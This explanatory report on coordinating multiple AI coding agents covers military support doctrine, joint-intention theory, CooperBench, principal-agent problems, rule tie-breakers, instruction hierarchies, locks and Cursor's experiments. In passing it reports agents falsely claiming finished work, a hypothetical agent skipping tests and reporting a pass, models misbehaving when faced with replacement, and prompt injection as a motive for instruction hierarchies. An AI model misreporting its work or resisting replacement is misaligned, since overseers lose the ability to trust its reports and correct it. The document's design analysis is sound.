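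A tolerance is one way to strike this balance. Suppose the security agent's estimate of when it will finish changes six times in an hour. If it announces every change to three other agents and each one replans, they make 18 new plans. Language-model agents would use tokens on each plan, and might drop work that was nearly done. With a tolerance, the security agent announces a new time only when its estimate differs from the published one by more than, say, 30 minutes. The others then have to leave half-hour gaps in their own plans, so a wider tolerance reduces interruptions but leaves machines idle for longer.

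A tolerance makes sense for times but not for decisions that other agents build on. If the security agent changes a column's type, every agent that planned around the old type is now wrong, however small the change looks to the security agent. The lead could require the security agent to announce such changes immediately and put a version number on its published plan. Before merging its work, an agent can then check that it planned around the current version. This check is important for language-model agents, which may still have the old plan in their context windows and continue to follow it.

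Decker and Lesser (1995), in *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms*, generalised partial global planning into separate coordination mechanisms, each for a particular feature of the agents' tasks. Their version handles deadlines and different kinds of agents, and the agents exchange less information about the overall plan. A lead can also limit what agents share by sending each one only the reservations that affect it. For example, the release agent needs to know that the login code is closed, but not how the security agent plans to fix the flaw.

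Prioritised planning uses a fixed order to decide which agent must change its plan when plans clash, while partial global planning lets any agent suggest a better arrangement. To combine the two, the security agent would publish its plan first, and the others would have a short period to point out duplicated work or propose small changes before the plan took effect. In the machine example, the database agent would ask for the one-hour delay during that period. After that, the security agent could still change its plan, but it would have to publish the new version and give the others time to adjust.

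## Setting what supporting agents owe

The test agent has to help with the patch as well as plan around the security agent's reservations. The lead's priority table has only one instruction about that help, which is to check the patch before doing other work. It doesn't cover what happens if the security agent asks for the wrong tests, or if half the machines fail at 2 p.m. The lead should settle such questions in advance, since she may not be reading her messages when one comes up.

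### What each side owes the other

In American doctrine, a supporting commander has to find out what the supported commander needs and meet those needs, within the priorities their superior has set. Joint Staff J7 stresses that he has to keep helping as the operation develops, rather than provide some forces and then "walk away". He should also send liaison officers to help the supported headquarters plan. Prescott adds that a supporting commander who lacks the means to do what is needed must tell the establishing authority and ask for more.

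The duty to find out matters because the supported commander may not know what to ask for. Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command* (2020) reports that this often happens with special operations, cyber and space units, whose abilities other commanders don't fully understand. Similarly, the security agent could ask for the standard login tests without knowing that the test agent can replay last week's real logins against the patch. The test agent should therefore answer a request by listing every useful test it could run.

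A second copy of the test agent could serve as a liaison officer by reading the security agent's plan while it is still a draft. This takes far fewer resources than sending an officer to another headquarters. But the copy has its own context window, so the original won't learn what the copy found unless the copy writes it down.

Joint Staff J7 also mentions a duty it calls "relatively unknown". A supporting commander who operates in another commander's area must coordinate with that commander to avoid disrupting his operations or hitting friendly forces. If a plan would do harm in that area, the supporting commander must change it, resolve the issue with the area's commander or consult their superior. The test agent would have this duty if it planned to load 10,000 invented customers into a database where the database agent was rehearsing the migration.

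The supported commander has duties too. He has to state his intent, meaning the purpose and the result he wants, and Joint Staff J7 expects him to keep updating his needs and priorities as the work goes on. If the security agent rewrites part of the patch at 1 p.m., the most useful test may change, so a request from Monday morning is no longer enough. The supported commander also has to learn what the supporting force can and can't do. If its help falls short, he should raise this with the supporting commander before going to their superior.

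### Who carries which risk

Joint Staff J7 makes the supported commander responsible for risk to the mission, which is why he can turn back a supporting plan. He might turn back a raid, for example, because it could set the local population against the whole operation or leave the raiding force in such danger that others have to rescue it. The supporting commander remains responsible for how he uses his own forces and for the risk to them. J7 expects each commander to pay attention to the other's risk as well.

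For a software agent, the "force" is whatever it must keep working. The security agent could reject a plan to run the known attack against the live website, because this might reveal the flaw to an attacker. The test agent could refuse to delete 40 slow tests to save time, because the release and database agents rely on them.

The lead should list what each supporting agent must still protect while it helps with the most urgent task. An officer knows to protect his troops without a written reminder, but an agent that has read only that the patch comes before its own work might well delete the tests.

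An agent's duty to support one task also gives way to a task that ranks higher. If the test agent is updating sample data for the migration when the patch arrives, it has to switch to the patch. It must then tell the database agent that the sample data will be late. By the same rule, if the security agent asks for help with a job that the table ranks below the migration, the test agent can make that job wait.

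### Acting on intent when the plan no longer fits

In mission command, a superior states what he wants and why, and subordinates decide how to do it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Prussian army some 150 years ago. Subordinates should show "disciplined initiative", acting on their own when circumstances change but staying within their superior's intent. Prescott lists four requirements. Subordinate and supporting commands must understand the intent and their part in it, know the result they are contributing to and the reason for it, and have the resources for the job. Their commander must control them as little as possible while remaining responsible for what they do.

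Suppose Monday's plan covers only the login page, but at 1 p.m. the test agent discovers that the known attack also works through the password-reset page. Because the lead's directive is that the known attack must fail, the test agent can test the reset page on the machines it already has and report the result at once. It can't fix the page, which is outside its mandate, or take a fifth machine.

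Joint Staff J7 advises commanders to check how people interpret a statement of intent before issuing it, because subordinates may read it very differently from how the commander meant it. The lead could easily do this with agents by showing each one the draft directive, asking what it would do if the attack worked through another page, and rewriting the directive if the answers differed. The answers can warn of problems, but good ones don't guarantee that the agents will behave well later.

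Hepworth and colleagues consider which principles of mission command a machine can meet. The assessments in the table come from a 2020 work by Bunker that they cite.

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? |
|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no |
| Mission orders | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no |
| Risk acceptance | Yes |
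| Competence | Yes |

"Yes and no" means the answer depends on context. A machine may follow an order for a simple task but misread a broad one that leaves a lot unstated. On trust, Hepworth and colleagues argue that a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't return it.

Bunker made these assessments before today's language-model agents existed, so they may underrate how well a machine can interpret an order in plain English. The "yes" for risk acceptance seems too generous. Hepworth and colleagues base it on machines' ability to quantify risks and choose a course of action, but that ability doesn't entitle an agent to accept a risk on the lead's behalf.

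They illustrate their approach with a fictional driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and simply reports this. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once he finds out.

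The order didn't cover a loss of contact, so the vehicle went past a limit based on its own reading of the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as mission command working properly, but the story just happens to end well. A lead can copy the numerical limit and add an instruction for loss of contact. For the test agent, she might write that if nobody answers within 30 minutes, it may carry on with work that is easy to undo but must leave the rest. That rule would suit the vehicle poorly because waiting could kill the soldier, so she has to choose the rule for each task.

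### When an agent may drop a commitment

In the 1990s, computer scientists tried to define exactly what members of a team owe one another. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions starts from the difference between ordinary traffic and a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by obeying signs but have no common goal, while drivers in a convoy share a goal, which gives them obligations to each other.

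Tambe summarises the theory in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). A team is jointly committed to a goal p, for a reason q, if three conditions hold.

1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually know that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each member either keeps p as its goal or, having privately learned that p is finished in one of these ways, is committed to letting the others know.

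The goal p becomes irrelevant if the condition q stops being true. Suppose p is "the patch passes its tests" and q is "the company still uses this login system". If the database agent learns that the company will switch the system off that evening, it has to tell the others, even though testing the patch isn't its job. No member can drop the goal because of something it has learned without telling the others.

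A team enters a joint commitment when one member sends the others a request and they all confirm it. A single refusal prevents the commitment. The security agent therefore can't treat silence from the test agent as a promise.

In a 1993 paper, Nicholas Jennings separated commitments (agents' pledges to act) from conventions (the rules for when an agent may reconsider a pledge and what it then owes the others). The duty to tell the team that a goal is finished is a convention. A lead could choose a stricter one, such as requiring the test agent to get permission before it drops a pledge, or a looser one for work that nobody else depends on.

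Under Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans, agents with the same goal must agree on a common "recipe", meaning the steps that will achieve the goal, because they could otherwise choose methods that cancel each other out. Agents who aren't doing a particular step must believe that those doing it have a way to do it, but they don't have to know the details. They must also intend that the step succeeds, which gives them a reason to help. The recipe can be incomplete. If nobody has taken on a step, agents may volunteer for it or persuade someone else to do it.

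In the running example, the agents would all have to agree that the patch is tested before it goes live. The test agent wouldn't have to explain its methods to the release agent, but it would have to pass on whatever the next step required. In one of Tambe's simulations, scouts who have finished scouting must also report where the enemy is, because the rest of the company needs this to choose its positions. Likewise, if the security agent has to know which tests failed, the test agent should report those failures, not just that testing has finished.

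### When a message is worth sending

Tambe became interested in these theories because simulated helicopter pilots kept failing as teams. In one run, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of its company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, a commander finished fighting and flew home alone, leaving its company behind. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it. Tambe's group first wrote an extra rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. Tambe then built STEAM, a system that instead gives agents general rules for teamwork, based mainly on joint intentions.

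Those rules could produce many messages. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) notes that in Jennings's own 1995 system, agents announced that a joint goal was achieved as soon as they believed it. Before sending a message, STEAM compares the burden of sending it with the likely harm of staying silent. Officers face a similar trade-off. Joint Staff J7 urges commanders to "over-communicate", but warns that too many reporting requirements can stifle subordinates' initiative.

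Let B be the value to the team of ending the task together, C_c the cost of a message, τ the probability that the others don't already know the news, and C_mt the cost of the confusion if they don't. Sending the message is worth B − C_c, and staying silent is worth B − τ · C_mt on average. An agent should therefore send the message if

τ · C_mt > C_c.

Suppose the test agent finishes early, and there is a 20% chance that the security agent won't notice and will waste 60 minutes. The expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, and a message takes the team only two, so it is worth sending. If both agents watch the same status page and the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes and the message isn't worth sending.

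An agent may also be unsure whether the task is really over. If δ is the probability that it is, and C_n is the cost of a false alarm, the condition becomes

δ · τ · C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) · C_n.

Suppose the machines are running slowly and the test agent estimates a 30% chance that it can't meet its 4 p.m. deadline. The security agent has no other way to know (τ = 1) and would lose 60 minutes if the deadline passed without warning, while a false alarm would cause 45 minutes of replanning. The left side is 18 minutes and the right side is 2 + 0.7 × 45 = 33.5, so the test agent shouldn't announce that it will miss the deadline.

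For such cases, STEAM has a second type of message, which warns of a threat to the commitment without declaring it over. Tambe assumes that this warning causes no needless replanning but is somewhat less useful. An agent sends one when it fails in its own role. If the team can't do without that role, STEAM looks for a substitute whose existing commitments aren't as critical, announces the change, and releases the substitute from any less important work that conflicts with the new role. A company whose scout had crashed would then choose another scout instead of waiting.

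STEAM uses only rough probabilities, such as low or high, and its designer sets the costs. A lead won't know the exact numbers either, but she can usually tell which misunderstandings would be serious. She could require a message whenever the test agent expects to miss a deadline, and let the agent decide whether smaller news is worth sending.

### How well language-model agents keep their promises

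Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested how well language-model agents work together when they have no built-in rules for teamwork, unlike STEAM's agents. They built 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four languages. In each task, two agents each try to add a different feature to the same code. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of the code. The agents work in separate copies and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

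For comparison, a single agent attempted both features. The table shows how many tasks each model completed. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report the drop as 30%, 41% and about 50% in different places. The 41% figure weights each difficulty level equally, and the 50% figure is for the leading models, but the raw counts are easier to interpret. A later abstract, published by MCML, a German machine-learning centre, gives an average drop of at least 30% and reports that pairs still fail on tasks where each agent can solve its own feature.

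Messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly change how many tasks succeeded. GPT-5 pairs completed about 28% of tasks with or without messages, even though some agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps communicating. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines successfully but never mentioned the parameter values their two halves had to share. The prompt may have contributed, since it repeatedly included instructions to coordinate by line number.

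The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand for their underlying causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner couldn't check. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions. In one of the broken promises, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

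Pairs that succeeded made more specific promises. They confirmed a division of work on both sides, named exact lines or files, or offered each other a choice between fully worked-out options. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of pairs when an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% otherwise. This is only a correlation, and avoiding a conflict doesn't mean the code works.

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better programmers. But the weakness hasn't disappeared, since some agents in Mediratta and colleagues' 2026 benchmark also broke their agreements. CooperBench tested agents as equals with no lead, so it doesn't show how well a supporting agent would behave under a clear directive.

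For future work, Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents back up their promises with something a partner can check, such as the exact definition of a function. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes the team's other proposals for future work, including contract-like agreements and regular checks that the two halves of the work fit together. A lead could also remove part of the problem by letting each agent read the other's branch, which the experiment didn't allow.

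### What the other agents can't see

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares delegation between agents to a problem economists study in employment and trade. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, without seeing everything it knows or does. Hidden information exists before the deal, as when a used-car seller knows the car is defective, and hidden action comes afterwards, as when an employee works less hard because nobody is watching.

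Rauba and colleagues identify three reasons why language-model agents are opaque to one another. Each agent has its own context window, which contains information the other lacks. An agent's behaviour also depends on billions of numerical parameters that are hard to interpret. Finally, its reasoning may stay private, so the other agent sees only an explanation written after the decision. In the running example, the test agent might have hidden information, such as that its login tests are out of date. It might also take a hidden action, such as skipping the slowest tests and reporting a pass.

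In their account, hidden information does no harm if the agents' goals agree and their reports are truthful. They think goals can conflict, and cite experiments in which models misbehaved when faced with replacement. A lead can take hidden information seriously without accepting that goals conflict. CooperBench's agents had compatible tasks and were given no reason to deceive each other, but a false report of finished work still misled a partner. If the other agent can't look at the work, an honest mistake is as hard to detect as a lie.

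An employer who can't observe effort can pay for results instead. In Rauba and colleagues' example, a mine owner pays a miner a bonus for finding gold. A bonus means little to a test agent, but the lead can still judge the agent by results she can check. She has to choose those results carefully, because if she counted finished test runs, the agent could do well by running many short ones. Logs that cover an agreed list of tests are better evidence.

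### A contract for the test agent

The lead's directive for the patch names the test agent as a supporting agent. A short contract can add what this requires of it.

| Term | What the test agent must do |
|---|---|
| Help | Test the patch on four machines from noon to 4 p.m. on Monday, ahead of all other work. |
| Needs | Send the security agent a list of possible tests by 11 a.m. and ask what is missing. |
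| Direction | Follow the security agent's order of testing, but choose the tests and how to run them. |
| Reports | Send the security agent and the lead the patch version, the tests run, the tests skipped and the logs. |
| Staying involved | Test each new version until the patch is live or the directive expires. |
| Own risk | Keep the test suite and shared sample data intact. Refuse any request that would damage them, and tell the lead. |
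| Initiative | Add tests that the lead's intent requires, if this delays the results by no more than 30 minutes. Ask about anything else outside the plan. |
| No answer | After 30 minutes, continue only with work that is easy to undo. |
| Ending | Tell the other agents immediately on learning that the task is finished, impossible or no longer needed. |

The security agent has to state what it needs, describe each change to the patch, and answer questions promptly. Before noon, both agents confirm the contract and the test agent lists the tests it will run. The lead can then compare that list with the logs.

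Suppose the full list has 80 tests, which take four machines four hours, and two of the machines fail at 2 p.m. Half of the tests are still to run, and on two machines they will take until 6 p.m. The test agent sends this message to the security agent and the lead:

> The results for patch version 3, due at 4 p.m., will be ready at 6 p.m. because two of the four machines failed at 2 p.m. So far, 39 tests have passed and one has failed (login with an expired session). The logs are attached. By 4 p.m., I can run 20 of the 40 remaining tests, or all 40 if I get two replacement machines now. I need the lead to decide on the replacement machines and the security agent to decide which tests to run first. Until then, I am running the remaining login tests.

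The security agent and the lead both need the message at once, because the security agent has to change its plan and only the lead can decide whether to take two machines from another task. If the machines had only slowed down, the first line of the message would have been "may be late", with an estimate of the odds. If neither the security agent nor the lead replies, the test agent keeps running the login tests, which are easy to undo, and by 4 p.m. the security agent has 60 results and a list of the 20 remaining tests.

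## Settling conflicts over instructions and shared resources

The test agent's contract covers its work with the security agent, but other clashes will arise. The security agent's plan might ruin something the database agent is working on, or the test agent might receive conflicting instructions. Agents can also get stuck waiting for each other's files. The lead can write rules for most of these cases in advance, so that agents need her only for the rest.

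### A procedure with time limits

Under the joint doctrine that Joint Staff J7 quotes, a commander whose operation would do harm in another commander's area must readjust the plan, resolve the issue with that commander, or consult their superior. The doctrine lists these as alternatives, but they also work well as successive steps, because each takes more of other people's time than the last. The duty to act falls on the commander who enters the area, and the passage makes no exception for one whose task has higher priority. Agents need a similar rule that assigns the duty to one of them, because if both changed their plans at once, the new plans might also clash.

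The passage sets no time limits, so the lead has to add them. Suppose at 2 p.m. the security agent wants to fill in its new column for every customer, which would change every row of the users table. That table is in the database agent's area, and the database agent is copying it to rehearse the migration. Changes made halfway through would spoil the copy.

| Step | Limit | What the security agent does |
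|---|---|---|
| Readjust | 5 minutes | Looks for a plan that avoids the harm, such as starting after the copy is complete |
| Resolve | 15 minutes | Sends the database agent its plan, the harm it expects, at least two options and a time for the reply |
| Consult | 30 minutes | Sends the lead one message with the option each agent prefers and what it would cost the other |
| No answer | None | Goes ahead if its task ranks higher and the harm is easy to repair. Otherwise, leaves the table alone |

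If the lead doesn't reply, the security agent can go ahead at 2:50 p.m., because the patch has priority and the database agent can make another copy. If the plan deleted customer data, the security agent would have to keep waiting.

The limits have to fit the deadline. If filling in the column takes 20 minutes and has to be done by 4 p.m., the security agent has 100 minutes to spare, and the full procedure uses 50. With a deadline of 2:30 p.m., it would have only ten minutes to spare, so it should message the database agent and the lead at the same time. The procedure also assumes that the plan is sound and merely inconvenient for someone else, so a mistaken plan needs different treatment.

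While the question is open, neither agent should do anything that would settle it. The security agent leaves the rows alone, releases any machines it had reserved for the job, and works on something else. If it has nothing else to do, the software that runs it should pause it, then restart it when a reply arrives or the time runs out. Leaving this to the agent may not work. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor's agents had a tool for waiting on one another's work but rarely used it. After a pause, the agent should reread the table before acting, since its context window contains only the old version.

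### Three legal tie-breakers

In multi-agent systems research, a "norm" is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an agent to do something. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018) surveys ways to handle conflicts between norms, where an agent can't follow one without breaking another.

In a direct conflict, two norms give opposite instructions about the same action, as when the release agent tells the test agent to delete a log and the lead forbids it. An indirect conflict depends on facts outside the norms. For example, the lead's instructions to keep the logs of failed tests and not to store passwords conflict only if those logs contain passwords. The test agent has to know what is in the logs to notice the conflict.

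According to a longer version of the survey by Santos and colleagues, all the detection methods it covers can find only conflicts between two norms. Suppose three agents each tell the test agent to use four machines at noon, when only ten are available. Any two instructions need eight machines, so a program that checks them in pairs would find no conflict, but all three need 12.

Once a program has found a conflict, it needs a way to choose. Researchers have borrowed three tie-breakers from law:

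- *Lex superior* favours the rule from the higher authority.
- *Lex specialis* favours the more specific rule.
- *Lex posterior* favours the later rule.

Sometimes only one criterion for ranking conflicting rules can apply. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) gives an example from table manners, in which a general rule gives way to a more specific one about asparagus. Nobody knows who made the two rules or when, so they can be ranked only by specificity.

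The tie-breakers can also give different answers. Suppose the test agent has these instructions about its logs.

| Instruction | From | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all test logs for 90 days | Lead | 1 September |
| Delete the logs of failed logins after one day, because they contain passwords | Security agent | 5 October |
| Delete all login logs after seven days, to free disk space | Release agent | 6 October |

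The test agent now has the log of a failed login. It should keep the log for 90 days if the higher authority's rule takes priority, one day if the most specific rule does, and seven days if the latest rule does.

According to *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), systems commonly apply the tie-breakers repeatedly until no conflicts remain. The tie-breaker a system applies first determines the outcome. Santos and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for every system, so the lead has to choose the order herself.

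She should probably put authority first. If specificity came first, any agent could override her instructions by writing a narrower one, and if recency came first, the last agent to send a message would always win. She can then use specificity to decide between rules from the same source, and recency to settle any remaining conflicts. She still needs recency because two rules can overlap without either being more specific. If the lead has written "delete login logs after seven days" and "keep the logs of failed tests for 90 days", the log of a failed login test falls under both.

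Putting authority first here would leave customers' passwords in the company's logs for three months. The lead wouldn't want this, so the test agent should tell her about the clash even though the tie-breaker has settled it. She can then write an exception to her own rule.

Santos and colleagues also describe methods that change one of the norms instead of overriding it. The lead could tell the test agent to remove the passwords and keep the rest of each log for 90 days. This serves both her purpose and the security agent's, and is better than any of the three answers from the tie-breakers. Nobody could work it out just from who gave each instruction and when, which is a good reason to state the purpose of each one. Until the lead decides, the test agent should restrict access to the logs instead of deleting them, because it can't undo a deletion.

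### Instruction hierarchies with few levels and many

AI companies train language models to apply a version of *lex superior*. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked instructions by their source and created training data to teach models this ranking. The system message, which usually comes from the developer, outranks the user's messages, which outrank text that a tool returns, such as the contents of a web page. One purpose of the ranking was to protect models from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page that the model will read.

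Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, argue that such hierarchies have too few levels for agents. OpenAI's published rules for its models have five. Models learn these levels in training as message types, so all instructions in messages of the same type have equal rank. If the test agent receives every other agent's instructions as user messages, its training gives it no basis for ranking them. A fixed ranking of the agents wouldn't help much, because priority depends on the task.

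Zhang and colleagues propose labelling each instruction with a number. The prompt begins with a direction to follow as many instructions as possible and, where two conflict, to obey the one with the lower number. If the numbers are equal, the model should obey the later instruction. The software around the agent assigns the numbers, for example based on who sent each instruction, so the ranking can change from one task to the next.

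To test whether models can follow such labels, the researchers built a benchmark of 853 tasks. In 427, the model solves a short programming problem while following instructions about style. Each problem comes with 12 style instructions in four groups, and conflicts occur only within a group. For example, the instructions in one group might call for indenting with two spaces, four spaces or a tab. There are up to 12 priority levels, and about six of the instructions should prevail. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions, with up to seven priority levels, to prompts from 46 real-world agents. The researchers assigned priorities at random and didn't present any of the conflicts as attacks.

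The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 scored over 99% on tests with only two levels, such as those where it must refuse to reveal its system message to a user.

A model could resolve most conflicts correctly and still get a low score, because it passed a task only if it followed every instruction that should have prevailed and, in the programming tasks, also wrote working code. A model with a 90% chance of following each of six instructions, independently of the others, would pass only 53% of the tasks (0.9^6). The two-level tests also asked for something different, so the gap of about 60 percentage points isn't due only to the extra levels.

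Zhang and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the programming tasks while keeping the number of prevailing instructions the same. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model, between a version with six levels and no conflicts and one with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. Levels and conflicts increased together, so it isn't clear which lowered accuracy more. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high effort, where it seemed to level off.

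The format of the labels also affected results. When the researchers switched to a format in which higher numbers win, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each lost about eight points on the programming tasks. In another test, the researchers changed the numbers by up to three without changing their order. This should have made no difference, but five of six models switched between passing and failing in 8% to 17% of cases. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

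Newer models may do better, but it would still be safer for the lead not to leave the ranking to a model. In the benchmark, an ordinary program compared the instructions' numbers to determine which should prevail. The lead could use a similar program to remove the losing instructions before the test agent reads them. The program would need to know which instructions conflict. The researchers knew this because they had built the conflicts themselves. For instructions in plain English, a language model could flag possible conflicts and the program could then apply the ranking. The program should also assign the numbers, since an agent that labelled its own messages could give them all the top priority.

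### Locks and deadlock

Even when their instructions are consistent, agents may need the same file or machine. A lock is a record that gives one agent exclusive use of a resource until that agent releases it.

Locks can cause deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever. Suppose the security agent has locked the login code and needs the schema file, while the database agent has locked the schema file and needs the login code. Neither can finish and release its lock until the other does.

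Deadlock requires four conditions: only one agent can use each resource at a time, agents keep their locks while they wait for other locks, nobody can take a lock away, and the agents wait in a circle, each for a lock the next one holds. Removing any one of them prevents deadlock.

A common method is to make every agent take its locks in a fixed order. If the login code comes before the schema file, the database agent must lock the login code first. If the security agent already holds the login code, the database agent waits without holding anything the security agent needs. This works for any number of agents, because they can wait on each other in a circle only if at least one is waiting for an item that comes earlier in the order than something it already holds, which the rule forbids.

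This method works poorly when an agent discovers halfway through a job that it needs an earlier item, because it then has to release its later locks and start again. Alternatively, the lead can let a program detect deadlocks and take a lock away from the lower-ranked agent. That agent loses little if it can save its unfinished work on a branch. If both agents instead gave up after a time limit and tried again, they could end up in the same deadlock.

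### Priority inversion and inheritance

A low-priority agent that holds a lock can also delay a more important one for much longer than its own work would take. Suppose the security agent is waiting for the schema file, which the database agent has locked. The database agent has two minutes of work left, but it needs the company's only build machine, which turns source code into a runnable program. The release agent is using that machine for another 30 minutes.

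The database agent ranks below the release agent, so it can't interrupt the build. It waits 30 minutes, works for two, and then releases the file. The security agent has the most urgent task but waits 32 minutes, mostly because of a build that ranks below the patch. Computer scientists call this priority inversion.

Under priority inheritance, an agent that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most important agent waiting for that lock. The database agent now ranks above the release agent. If it may also interrupt the build, it finishes in two minutes and returns to its normal rank. How much this delays the release agent depends on whether the build can pause.

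| Rule | Security agent gets the file after | Build finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| No inheritance | 32 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Inheritance, but no interruptions | 32 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Inheritance, and the build pauses | 2 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Inheritance, and a 50-minute build starts again | 2 minutes | 52 minutes |

Inheritance can help even without interruptions. If the release agent had two more 30-minute builds in the queue, the database agent would normally wait for all three, and the security agent would wait 92 minutes. With inheritance, the database agent goes next, and the security agent still waits 32 minutes.

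In *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (1990), Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and John Lehoczky analysed this method for programs that share a single processor. They showed that simple inheritance doesn't prevent deadlock, and that an urgent task may have to wait for several locks in turn. If the security agent needed three files, each locked by a different agent that needed two minutes on the build machine to finish with it, the security agent would wait six minutes.

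Their stricter version, the priority ceiling protocol, solves both problems. Each lock has a ceiling, the priority of the most important task that might use it. A task can take a new lock only if it ranks above the ceilings of all locks that other tasks hold. The patch might need both the schema file and the login code, so both have the highest ceiling. While the database agent holds the schema file, the release agent can't lock the login code, even though the code is free. The security agent therefore never finds its files locked by two other agents at once.

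The drawback is that the release agent sometimes has to wait for a file nobody is using. The designer also needs to know in advance which tasks might use which locks. This is realistic for spacecraft software, but a coding agent often finds out which files it needs only as it works. Agents' published reservations would provide some of this information.

NASA's Mars Pathfinder is the best-known case of priority inversion. The spacecraft landed in July 1997, and within days its computer began to reset itself. A low-priority task that handled weather data held a lock that an urgent task needed. The urgent task managed the data bus, which connects parts of the spacecraft. Medium-priority tasks then kept the weather task from running, so it couldn't release the lock. When the urgent task missed its deadline, another part of the software detected this and reset the computer.

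Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, later explained that the resets didn't destroy data the spacecraft had already collected but did postpone the rest of the day's activities. Engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the system on Earth. The operating system offered priority inheritance as an option, but it was off for that lock, so the engineers turned it on remotely.

The resets restored the computer but didn't remove the cause, so the fault could happen again. A lead who could only restart a stuck security agent would have the same problem, because the agent would soon be waiting for the same file.

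Software agents need two further limits on inheritance. Inherited priority should cover only the work needed to release the lock, or the database agent could use it to continue with the rest of the migration. It should also expire, because a language model's estimate of two minutes may be badly wrong. After, say, five minutes, the database agent would have to save its work on a branch, restore the schema file to a usable state and release the lock.

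### What happened when Cursor's agents shared locks

These methods assume that programs take and release locks correctly, which language-model agents may not do. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post by Lin, describes Cursor's attempts to have many agents work on one project. At first, all the agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its entry. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

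Agents held the lock for too long or didn't release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. In a later post, Lin put the figure at one to three agents and added that more detailed prompts didn't help.

Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read the file at any time, but the system rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

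To fix this, Cursor gave the agents different roles. In one early version, a planner wrote a plan, a lead agent carried it out with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether to continue. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor then combined planning and leadership in a single agent, but that agent had too many jobs. It sometimes stopped work at random, did the workers' tasks itself, or declared the project finished too early.

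In Cursor's final design, a planner owns the whole project and can hand parts of it to subplanners. Each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it reports its results and concerns to the planner that requested the task. Cursor removed an agent that checked and combined the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

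Cursor's final system lets agents sort out the result when they edit the same file, rather than trying to prevent every clash. Cursor also stopped requiring the code to be free of errors after every change, because a single small mistake could halt the whole system as many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin suggests having an agent regularly fix the remaining errors in a separate version before release. During a week-long project to build a web browser, the system made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak.

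All of this comes from Cursor's report on its own system. Cursor changed the models and prompts as well as the structure, so we can't tell from the report how much each change helped. The quality of the browser is also in dispute. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as writing that it "kind of works". emsh.cat (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, objects that Cursor's announcement included no working version or demonstration that others could reproduce. Lin later wrote that the browser was never meant for outside use and that Cursor had expected imperfect code.

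The dispute casts more doubt on the final design's success than on the problems with locks. Cursor had little reason to invent those problems, although a bad first design makes the later one look better. The agents also ran on models from late 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

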